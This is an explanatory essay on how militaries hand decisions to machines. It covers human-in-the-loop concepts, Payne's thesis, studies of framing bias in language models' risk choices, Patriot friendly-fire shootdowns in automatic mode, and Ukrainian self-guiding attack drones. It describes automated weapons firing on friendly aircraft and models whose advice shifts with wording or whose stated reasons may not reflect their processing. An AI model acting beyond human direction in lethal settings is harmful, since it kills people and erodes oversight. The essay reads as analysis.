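# Machine decisions in human-directed war, from tactics to strategy

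## What does it mean for machines to decide while people direct the war?

Armed forces use software to make or shape choices that soldiers, staffs and political leaders used to make by themselves. Some of this software is built into weapons and can fire them. Other software, usually called a decision-support system, runs at a headquarters, where it sorts information, proposes targets or drafts plans for an officer to approve. Governments still decide whether to fight and for what purpose.

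Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy and psychology at King's College London, argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that handing decisions to machines changes war more deeply than nuclear weapons did, because every earlier weapon left the decisions to human minds. Whether he is right depends on which decisions have moved to machines and how completely, and soldiers and engineers already have most of the terms needed to describe this.

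### The three levels of war

The early nineteenth-century Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz divided war into strategy and tactics. A Soviet officer, Aleksandr Svechin, proposed an operational level in the 1920s, and the US Army made it doctrine only in 1982, according to a history in Military Review. The strategic level covers the use or threat of force for political ends, including decisions about whether to fight, escalate or stop. The operational level covers planning and running a campaign, which links many engagements to one military aim. The tactical level covers fighting single engagements, including decisions about whether and when to fire at a target.

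Suppose a trading state depends on a narrow strait, and a neighbour begins firing missiles at its ships from trucks hidden along the coast. At the strategic level, the president decides to end the attacks by force, but rules out strikes on the neighbour's towns and anything that would draw in the neighbour's larger ally. At the operational level, a general and a staff compare several candidate plans, or courses of action, and choose a three-week campaign to blind the coastal radars, then hunt the launchers, then bring convoys through under escort. At the tactical level, an armed drone over the coast road detects a truck under a tarpaulin on the ninth night, and a person or a machine must decide whether to fire.

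The truck matters only because of the strait. The US Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), says that without the higher levels of war, tactical fighting breaks up into "disconnected and unfocused actions", and that events on the ground should in turn correct the higher-level aims. A single shot can affect strategy very quickly, for example if the truck turns out to carry advisers from the neighbour's ally.

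So the boundaries between the levels of war are blurred. A writer for the Australian Army Research Centre concludes that the operational level is largely a social construction, useful in complex wars and absent from simpler ones. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect it to shrink, since satellite links already let a leader in the capital watch and direct a single strike. The levels are still a good way to sort machine decisions, because the questions at each level differ so much. Camera footage might settle whether an object is a launcher, but not whether a strait is worth a wider war.

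### Direction and decision

Directing a war means setting its aims and limits and being able to change them as the war goes on. Deciding means choosing one action over others in a particular situation. The president directs the strait campaign, while whoever chooses whether to fire at the truck makes a decision.

Armies separated directing from deciding long before they had computers. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the nineteenth century, gave commanders general directives instead of detailed orders, and Simonetti and Tripodi trace today's "mission command" to that practice. Under mission command, a superior states what to achieve and leaves the method to the person nearer the action. By this standard, a general who never hears about the truck is still directing the war. A lieutenant decides, and the general trusts the lieutenant because they have the same training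 and a lieutenant can usually tell when an order no longer fits.

Machines could take over the lieutenant's decisions in steps. In the first week, a drone operator studies the video and fires. In the second week, software marks likely launchers, forty an hour, and after a long run of correct marks the operator approves each new one almost as soon as it appears. By the third week, the launcher crews can fire and drive off within four minutes, so the general lets the drones attack by themselves inside a marked zone. A planning program also ranks the courses of action for the next day, and every morning the general takes the one at the top. Nobody has changed the president's aim or crossed her limits, and she can halt the whole campaign tonight with a phone call. She still directs the war, although hardly anyone below her decides anything.

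Handing a decision to a machine is delegation. In the example, the general delegates openly through the order about the marked zone. The operator who approves every mark without real review also delegates, but quietly, since the records will show a human decision each time.

People can also gradually lose direction of a war through decisions made at lower levels. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), Payne pointed out that a commander has to put intent into a machine beforehand, as goals and rules of engagement, whereas people often discover what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only as events unfold. If peace talks open, a lieutenant who has heard the news may hold fire without waiting for an order, but a drone still running on earlier rules will not. The president keeps directing the war only if a changed aim reaches the machine before it acts, in a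 form it can apply. Economists call the general difficulty the principal–agent problem, the risk that whoever acts for another does something the other did not want. Armies have always faced this problem, but Payne thinks that machines' speed and strange reasoning make it worse.

### The decision cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Soldiers call it the OODA loop. Over the coast road, the drone observes by gathering data with its camera and radar. Orienting means making sense of the data by recognising that the object is a truck as long as a launcher, that launchers used this road yesterday, and that there are no houses nearby. Deciding means choosing to fire, wait or take another look. Acting means launching the weapon, and the result feeds the next round of observing. The side that completes the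 loop faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already passed.

Software entered the loop mostly in its early steps. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that decision-support systems mainly help with observing and orienting, by combining scattered reports into one picture. The same systems can then generate and rank courses of action, which takes them into the third step, deciding. Simonetti and Tripodi accept that automation will speed up observation, orientation and action, but hold that the decision itself will still require a person because it calls for judgement and professional experience.

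That line is hard to hold in practice, because orienting settles much of the decision. Once a program has labelled the truck "launcher, 94 per cent" and put it at the top of a list, the operator is approving or rejecting a target that the program picked out. Speed also makes the line harder to hold. According to the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, used the word "hyperwar" in 2017 for a conflict in which human decisions have almost vanished from the loop.

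How much a person still does depends on whether they are in, on or out of the decision loop. A person "in the loop" approves each action, so a drone that finds a truck does not fire until the operator approves. A person "on the loop" supervises and can stop the system, so the drone gives ten seconds' warning and then fires unless the operator intervenes. When the person is "out of the loop", somebody activates the drone for a certain area and certain hours and takes no further part. The US Defense Department made much the same distinctions in a 2012 directive, which Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, summarises as semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons.

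If the person does nothing, a strike that needs approval does not happen, while a supervised strike goes ahead. This makes supervision very sensitive to workload. If one person supervises twelve drones that each flag one target a minute, they have five seconds per target. If checking a target properly takes twenty seconds, they can check only three of the twelve each minute, and the other nine strikes go ahead because nobody objected in time.

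Weapons that people only have to activate are not new. Some of the fielded air-defence systems and loitering munitions listed in *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) can already work this way under defined conditions. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an American missile designed to carry six small anti-armour munitions up to 190 miles. A person chose the group of vehicles, and each munition then searched for and attacked one vehicle without a person choosing which. So people can still have a fair amount of control when they are "out of the loop", provided that the area is small, the time is short and the contents of the area are well known.

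Payne accepts that keeping a person in the loop is plainly right in some situations, since it is better to lose a robot than to kill the wrong people. But he calls pausing for guidance a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines respond at machine speed.

### How a machine arrives at a choice

Here, a machine "decides" when its output determines which action is taken. This does not imply that the machine has a mind. The systems that produce these outputs vary widely, and an objection that is sound against one type may not apply to another at all. Wood and colleagues therefore want to keep the word "AI" out of these debates as far as possible.

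The oldest type applies fixed rules that people wrote. A ship's gun might fire at any object that approaches above a set speed, is on course to hit the ship, and sends no friendly signal. Engineers can list the rules behind any shot. An article in Skeptic likens such programs to checklists, which are transparent and static. In a situation the rule-writers never imagined, the gun applies whichever rule matches.

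In reinforcement learning, designers do not write the rules for acting. They write a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and let a program try actions in simulation, perhaps millions of times, while an algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The product is a policy, a function that takes in a situation and returns an action, and training pushes it towards the largest expected total reward. Suppose the designers of the drone award 10 points for destroying a launcher, take away 100 for hitting a civilian truck, and give nothing for holding fire. If *p* is the probability that the truck is a launcher (an image-recognition program might supply it), then firing is worth

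10*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

which exceeds zero only when *p* is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent. Cut the penalty from 100 to 20 and the drone fires at anything above 67 per cent. Nobody wrote a rule with 91 in it. The threshold fell out of the scores, and whoever chose the scores may never have worked it out. For one truck the sum takes a minute. For a campaign of thousands of linked choices no one can do it by hand, and trained systems can arrive at actions that surprise their makers; Payne speaks of game-playing programs whose moves are "radical, unexpected and altogether inhuman".

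Language models are AI systems that can reason, advise and act in words. They first learn to predict the next piece of text from large amounts of human writing, and are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. An officer can give one the president's aim in ordinary sentences and get back a plan with reasons. Those reasons deserve some caution because the model generates them as more text, and they may not match what went on inside it. In a rule-based program, by contrast, the listed rules are what produced the result. Armed forces are nonetheless adopting language models. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the US Department of War plans to bring commercial models such as Grok onto its classified and unclassified networks.

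On a single night in the strait campaign, the escort ships' guns could be following fixed rules and the drone a learned policy, while a language model drafts the plan for the morning.

### Where the thesis comes from

Thomas K. Adams made an early version of the argument in the US Army War College's journal, in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He saw war leaving "human space", the battlefield that people can see and hear. Radar had started this shift by letting crews fire on enemies who appeared only as green marks on a screen. He argued that coming systems would be so fast, small and numerous, and would make the battlefield so complex, that people could not direct them. By "direct" he meant running the fight from moment to moment; he thought people might still set the overall objectives, or at the extreme only choose whether to enter a war. His timetable was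 poor, but his reasoning about speed and numbers does not depend on it. He cited a US Senate committee's hopes that a third of deep-strike aircraft would be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen, and the United States missed both targets.

Payne and Kareem Ayoub, a medical and AI researcher at Oxford, shifted the focus from speed to psychology in *Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They began with the mental habits that shape human strategy, then considered how AI would affect decisions that had always depended on those habits. They expected narrow systems, each good in one setting, to disturb the balance of power very soon, and left general AI for later.

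Payne set out his full thesis in 2018. Earlier technologies changed how people fought, he wrote, but strategy remained the work of "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds". He counted nuclear weapons among these technologies, because the people threatening to use them still had human fears and made human mistakes. A machine that makes decisions lacks this human background. He expected the change to come first in tactics, where goals are clearer and data less ambiguous, and to reach strategy partly through the accumulated effect of tactical victories. The publisher's summary of his book from the same year, *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, makes the bolder claim that the revolution in strategy will be bigger than anything in three thousand years of military history.

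Payne's leading examples in 2018 were programs that had mastered Go and poker. Language models learn from what people have written, so they fit the picture of an alien intelligence less well. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he tested them as decision-makers in simulated nuclear crises.

Many soldiers and scholars think the thesis mistakes a new tool for a new kind of war. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *UK Land Power* (2023), holds that war is by nature political, human and violent, and that this does not change. *Waiting for Skynet*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, goes as far as calling autonomous devices "something of an illusion". On this view people build the machines, order them into action and answer for what they do, and human judgement remains in the code as the assumptions of whoever wrote it. By the same reasoning, in the strait, engineers scored the drone's outcomes,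 the general drew the zone, and any court would summon the general. Payne could accept all of this, since his claim concerns what picks the action. The disagreement is over whether arranging a choice in advance amounts to making it. It is easy to say that it does for the gun on the escort ship, whose rules might fit on a page, but harder for a drone that fires at 91 per cent, a figure nobody chose.

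## Do machines decide differently from people?

Payne argues that AI changes war more than nuclear weapons did. On this account, evolved, embodied and social minds have always made strategy, and nuclear weapons raised the stakes enormously without changing those minds. AI does not have a mind of this kind, so it changes strategy more deeply. The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI does not share human psychology.

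### Strategy as the work of human minds

Hormones, fear and tiredness affect what an embodied mind decides, often without the person noticing. An evolved mind also has habits that natural selection shaped. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, Payne traces strategy back to early human groups, which beat their rivals by bringing more fighters or by surprising them. Both methods work better with what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and intend. A leader needs it to keep allies together and to deceive enemies.

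The evolutionary history is the weakest part of Payne's argument. T. Greer pointed out in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War* that archaeologists find plenty of evidence of war after the last ice age but much less from the Pleistocene, the earlier epoch in which humans evolved. Roughly 10 to 15 per cent of foraging societies had no experience of war when anthropologists first reached them. Greer also asked whether Payne had described human psychology or only Western psychology, since optimism about one's own chances seems to take a different form in East Asia.

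Payne's argument assumes that people have made every strategic decision so far and that their minds have some habits in common. He could give up the claim that war produced those habits, because the argument doesn't depend on it.

### Why Payne thinks the bomb changed less

When the American strategist Bernard Brodie heard about the atomic bomb, he apparently said that everything he had written was obsolete. Payne thinks Brodie was wrong, because leaders with nuclear weapons still made threats, guessed at each other's resolve and worried about their credibility. In the 1950s and 1960s some theorists tried to make this behavior more rational with game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each side's best move depends on the other's. They hoped it would let leaders use force in calculated amounts.

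Payne's main evidence against the theorists is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put nuclear missiles in Cuba and misjudged what would follow. President John F. Kennedy worked out a response with a group of advisers known as ExComm, whose meetings were recorded. Payne writes that Kennedy was deliberate and calculating, but that his behaviour had little in common with the theorists' abstract rationality. The surviving tapes and a memoir by his brother Robert show people "feeling their way forward amid great confusion and fear". Each leader also relied on theory of mind to imagine what the other was thinking. Payne concludes that AI can take the emotion out of strategy, which game theory could never do.

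Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of nuclear strategy and the psychology of policymaking, thought the bomb was revolutionary. Once both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, the side losing a war could still annihilate the other. No loser had ever had that power, and Jervis thought it made war between nuclear states extremely unlikely. Payne accepts that the prospect of nuclear war seems to have sobered leaders on all sides.

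The two scholars differ mainly over what makes a change deep. There is a strong case that the bomb deeply changed how states behave, and AI has not yet had a comparable effect. Payne judges depth by what kind of mind makes the decision, which the bomb did not change.

### The habits that machines might lack

According to a review from Air University Press, Payne holds that nuclear weapons strengthened biases people already had. Overconfidence is the easiest of these to measure. Jeffrey Friedman, who teaches government at Dartmouth, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that statements the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only about 60 per cent of the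 time. A minister who relies on such officials will treat a plan that fails four times in ten as nearly certain. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, so people can correct at least some of their overconfidence without a machine.

Groupthink is the pull towards agreement inside a close group. Advisers keep their doubts to themselves, so the leader hears the same opinion from all of them. Anger makes people more certain of their beliefs and decisions, as Greer notes in The Strategy Bridge, so an angry leader and a sad one may draw different conclusions from the same intelligence report.

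Prestige can even be the aim of a war. An official in Lyndon Johnson's administration estimated in a memo that 70 per cent of the reason for escalating in Vietnam was to avoid humiliation. The other 30 per cent was to keep the country out of Chinese hands and to help the South Vietnamese live more freely.

Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. It belongs to prospect theory, a mathematical account of how people choose under risk, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979. People, on this account, judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each further unit matters a little less than the one before. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, worked out, the standard estimates give these scores:

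a gain of *x* scores *x*^0.88

a loss of *x* scores −2.25 × *x*^0.88

Suppose that an enemy landing traps 200 marines on an islet in the strait. Withdrawing by night will certainly cost 100 lives, while waiting for a convoy gives an even chance of losing all 200 marines or none. The certain loss of 100 scores about −129. Losing all 200 scores about −238, so an even chance of that scores about −119. A person who values losses in this way therefore gambles on the convoy. A machine that minimises expected losses ranks the two options equally, because the expected loss is 100 deaths in each case.

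The person would also gamble at slightly worse odds, up to about a 54 per cent chance of losing everyone. At that point waiting means losing 109 lives on average, and the person still prefers it to losing 100 for certain.

The exponent produces this result because it is below 1, so the second hundred deaths add less to the score than the first hundred. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both options and cancels out, but it matters when an action could bring either a gain or a loss. With an even chance of each, a commander who thought this way would risk 100 lives only for the chance to save about 250.

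Wording can reverse the choice about the marines, which psychologists call a framing effect. If the staff counts all 200 as already lost, withdrawing saves 100 for certain, which scores about 58, while waiting offers an even chance of saving 200, which scores about 53. The person therefore withdraws, although the situation on the islet is the same.

The sums leave out the part of prospect theory that describes how people misweigh probabilities. They also depend on the objective the designers gave the machine. If they had scored losses with the exponent of 0.88, the machine would have waited for the convoy too.

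### Moves that no person would make

Game-playing programs fit Payne's picture best. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In the second game it played a move that a human would choose about once in ten thousand times, according to its own model of human play. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games. It then played against itself, in training that favoured whatever won, and this allowed it to depart from human habits.

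Payne attributes part of the difference to satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, which people do because their time and attention are limited. Training by reward keeps pushing a program towards a higher score even after it has found a good enough option, however odd the resulting move looks to an expert. AlphaGo shows what such training can produce when nobody disputes the goal, because Go has fixed rules and an agreed way to decide the winner.

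### What language models pick up from people

Language models learn from writing that carries a great deal of human culture, much of it about fear, pride and revenge. *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether they also pick up human attitudes to risk. It gave five models short scenarios with three options each. The safe option brought half a point for certain, the middle one an even chance of one point, and the riskiest a one-in-four chance of two points, so all three were worth half a point on average. In the scenarios about states, the options were to negotiate, to match the rival's forces or measures, or to escalate. Each scenario had one version about a threatened loss and another about an opportunity. The table shows the share of decisions in which the models chose either of the two riskier options.

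| Scenario | Version about a loss | Version about an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Border dispute, in French | 75% | 60% |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% |
| Championship game | 92% | 11% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% |

In the maritime and border crises, the models took more risk when they were losing, as prospect theory predicts for people, but the risk was nearly always moderate. Across the three English-language scenarios about states, they chose to escalate in only one of about 720 decisions. In the career scenario they took less risk when they were losing, and in the merger scenario framing made little difference. Payne writes in his abstract that framing effects were far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones, but in his figures the largest effect by far is in a civilian scenario,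 the championship game.

Payne then removed the stories and gave two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, the same choices in mathematical notation. They answered that the options were equal 396 times out of 400. When he made them choose, they always took the certain option, whether the problem involved losses or gains. He concluded that the models' bias came from language, which he called "the heuristic that does the reasoning."

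The experiment supports this less firmly than it seems. The two versions of each story describe different situations. For example, a coach who is fifteen points behind with two minutes left has a reason to gamble that a coach in a tied game lacks. Also, in the mathematical answers that Payne prints, o3 starts from a linear value function, which makes indifference the correct answer.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, changed the wording of scenarios while keeping the facts the same. In one scenario, the safe option was described either as 200 of 600 people living for certain or as 400 dying for certain. Six models made 11,519 choices across scenarios like this. When they had nothing else to read, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every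 time under the gain wording and 38 per cent of the time under the loss wording.

The models could also read up to four information cards about the options before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap shrank to 4 points, while GPT-4o-mini's grew slightly, from 60 points with no cards to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so a smaller gap may only mean that they pushed the models towards the safe option under either wording. Still, GPT-4o-mini's result shows that more information doesn't reliably remove the effect. Among 198 students who saw similar scenarios, the gap was 19 points when they had read one card or none, smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards. The comparison is rough, though, because the students saw each topic in only one wording.

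These six models had to answer directly, without reasoning step by step first, which seems to matter a great deal. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave simple gambles to 20 models and 360 people and compared their choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the highest expected payoff. The leading models that reason before answering closely matched that agent, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people, though Ge and colleagues had picked the gambles to bring out human departures from the agent's rule. By comparing related open models, they traced most of the difference between the reasoning and conversational models to training in mathematical reasoning.

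No leading model made choices much like a person's, though. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42. Gain or loss wording swayed the conversational models more than it swayed people, so some models exaggerate the human framing bias rather than simply reproduce it.

The reasoning models in Payne's experiment did not decide by calculation alone. In the military scenarios, o3 worked out that the options had equal expected values about 85 per cent of the time, yet in the maritime and border crises it still took more risk when it was losing. The likeliest explanation is that Payne used stories about threatened territory, while Ge and colleagues used bare gambles with stated payoffs. A military staff that asks a model for advice will send it something closer to Payne's stories.

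Advice can shift with wording as well. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports tests of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on high-stakes questions that state the same probability as either a gain or a loss. Rewording changed the recommendation in about a third of the matched sets, according to the summary by Chandramouli and Gernand. Most of these changes were to or from "uncertain" rather than direct reversals.

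Loss aversion carries over from people to models much less than framing effects do. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between sure amounts and even gambles over sums of up to £12. The loss factors that best fitted their choices, which measure how heavily losses weigh relative to gains, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. The standard human estimate is 2.25, and a recent pooling of many studies puts it at 1.96. When they asked the models how each outcome would feel, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of what loss aversion would suggest. Those ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices.

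In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each one. Each pattern was then most active on other texts that clearly involved the same emotion. This shows that the model represents emotions internally, though not that it feels them, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine strategist from which emotion is absent.

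Payne's premise therefore holds well for systems that learn by playing against themselves, but only partly for language models. This is awkward for his thesis because language models are the most likely systems to reach the strategic level, since a president can state aims to them in ordinary sentences. Their mix of habits matches no human's, so a president who expected one to react like a person or to rely purely on calculation would sometimes be wrong.

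### Which human is the machine compared with?

Many critics of autonomous weapons object mainly to the absence of a human mind. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replies that these critics imagine a human who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls fear and anger, and reliably turns thought into action. He argues that no such person exists, least of all in combat.

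Heller takes an example used by Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation. A soldier comes upon children playing with realistic toy guns while their frightened mother looks on. To spare them, the soldier has to see from the mother's face that she is afraid, not angry, recognise that the children are playing, infer that they are taking no part in the fighting, and lower the gun. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a close friend die, the children are fifteen years old, and there is fighting all around. The soldier could kill them by making a mistake at any of those steps.

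Laboratory studies support his account of how such mistakes happen. In experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or something harmless such as a phone. They wrongly shot Black men more often than white men. They could tell guns from harmless objects equally well whether the man was Black or white, but they needed less certainty before firing at a Black man. In a similar study, American military cadets more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

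Heller accepts that human understanding will sometimes save lives, and that the children with toy guns may be such a case. His main point is that if people under fire are as unreliable as the research suggests, a machine that decides differently might well decide better. He also denies that autonomous weapons decide anything, but his main point does not depend on that.

But the comparison has to use a real machine as well as a real soldier. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Payne said that people who give a machine their intentions also give it assumptions they may not know they have. He mentioned a face-recognition system whose training data contained few Black faces and which made grossly offensive errors about Black people that nobody had intended. A weapon trained on such data could repeat the prejudice in Heller's shooting experiments, even though it would not be exhausted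 or afraid.

### Would less emotion be safer?

Payne lists human failings in strategy but sees no reason in principle to think that replacing human biases with AI would be safer. Mental short cuts save effort and often work. During the Cuban missile crisis, fear was part of how the leaders deliberated, and he takes the crisis as evidence that human psychology is not necessarily a weakness in strategy. A machine that minimised expected losses would feel no such fear and would weigh nuclear war only by the value its designers had assigned to it.

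Prestige is a harder case, because it is partly a bias and partly something people want. Payne describes injured pride as one way people discover their aims during a war. A machine without pride might ignore a provocation. That is an improvement if the pride was a mistake, but the machine has failed to serve its principals if they cared about their prestige.

The Vietnam memo shows how large the gap could be. Suppose Johnson's officials had given a planning machine only the two aims that concerned Vietnam and China, and had left out the aim of avoiding humiliation because it was embarrassing to write down. By the memo's estimate, those two aims made up 30 per cent of what the officials wanted. The machine might have advised them to leave years earlier. It might also have recommended far heavier bombing if nobody had told it how much the administration cared about world opinion.

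## Which decisions in combat do machines already make?

Armed forces first delegated firing decisions to machines in situations like a missile attack on a ship, decades before anyone built a language model. The crew's aim is to destroy the missile before it arrives, and engineers can turn that into a handful of rules. The officials in the Vietnam memo had less simple aims and would have struggled to write them down for a machine.

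### Guns and missiles that fire by themselves

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range. According to the American Security Project, in its autonomous mode it selects targets with its radar, assesses the threat they pose and fires without an order. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second, so a gun with a range of two kilometres has about two seconds to stop it, too little time for a sailor to approve each shot. The captain decides whether to switch the mode on, and engineers decide beforehand what counts as a threat, but the software chooses which object to fire at and when.

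Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, connects a ship's radar to long-range missiles. It can fire by itself, but crews usually don't let it. Montgomery (2019) explains in *Trust in the Machine* that in peacetime the US Navy sets Aegis to wait for an operator's permission, and that a key switch can disable the launchers. Montgomery, a naval officer, thinks this practice relies on outdated assumptions about how much time a crew will have. She illustrates this with a fictional scene in which Chinese missiles sink a destroyer in the South China Sea less than five seconds after the crew sounds the alarm.

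She also says that captains accept the risk because an accidental launch near a Chinese-held reef could look like an attack on China. A captain choosing the mode therefore weighs losing a ship against starting a crisis, and the software does not make that judgement.

### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

Patriot is the US Army's mobile air-defence missile system, in service since 1984. An operator is in the loop in its semi-automatic mode, but only on the loop in its automatic mode, where the operator can do nothing except stop a shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that he once asked a contractor's engineer where the automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

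Few friendly aircraft fly at the edge of space, but Patriot covers lower, busier skies, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic. After the war, the Army trusted the automatic mode and reduced the experience and training of its crews.

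In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably lost power without the airmen noticing. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so the newly trained battery crew had little outside information with which to check the classification. FlightGlobal describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", but this seems to refer to the missing communications links and leaves unclear whether the crew or the system fired.

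Accounts differ on whether a soldier authorised the shot. US Central Command found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) attribute the shootdowns to the automatic mode. Even if a soldier did authorise the shot, the software had already made the most important choice by classifying the aircraft as a missile.

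After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The officer had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on an American F-18, killing the pilot. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

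The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. It also shot down two coalition aircraft by mistake, and these mistakes were nearly a fifth of its eleven engagements. The share was that high because almost everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile, and Patriot mistakenly shot down about one in 20,000.

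A designer might deliberately accept such errors. The MIT slides suggest that failing to launch at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch would kill fewer than ten. If the numbers are 1,000 and 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. That threshold makes sense for a missile heading towards a crowded base. The Tornado, though, looked like a weapon aimed at the battery itself. If such a weapon would have killed five soldiers, and a mistaken launch two airmen, the threshold rises to 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Because the thresholds differ so much, a single rule to fire when in doubt can't be right for both cases, even if it sounds cautious.

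The software was partly to blame, but so was the friend-or-foe equipment, which the Board found had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. In a third incident, an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further and barred Patriot from firing without its permission. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, but luckily no more missiles came.

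### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, armies delegate decisions to machines mainly because pilots lose the radio link to their drones. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Jamming can cut the connection just before the drone reaches its target.

Self-guiding drones get round this by needing the pilot only until the final approach. The pilot flies towards the area, searches the video and marks a target on the screen. Software then tracks the image of that target from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the link after that, the drone carries on until it hits. The software usually flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds.

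The pilot still chooses the target but no longer steers, and may also lose the chance to call off the attack. If a child runs into view, the pilot can turn away only while the link still works.

Some of these systems do slightly more than follow an image. A Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters (November 2025) that his drone's software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he sets a rough marker two or three kilometres off during the approach, the drone adjusts its aim to the car by itself. The software then identifies which object he meant. Mex said that without such guidance he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

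How much the software helps depends on how well pilots do without it. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* in March 2025 that it raised the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. That would reduce the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven (at 15 per cent) to 1.3 (at 75 per cent). But in 2024 a Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor put the success rate at 30 to 50 per cent for most units, and as little as 10 per cent for new pilots. Starting from 40 per cent, the software only reduces the number of drones per hit from 2.5 to 1.3. So it probably makes the biggest difference for beginners, who can learn to use some of these drones in half an hour.

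Use of this guidance has grown quickly, though perhaps not as quickly as Ukraine's military planned. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that about 0.5 per cent of the country's drones, roughly 10,000, had it, and that the military wanted it in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. In November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder found dozens of such systems in use, some of them in thousands of drones.

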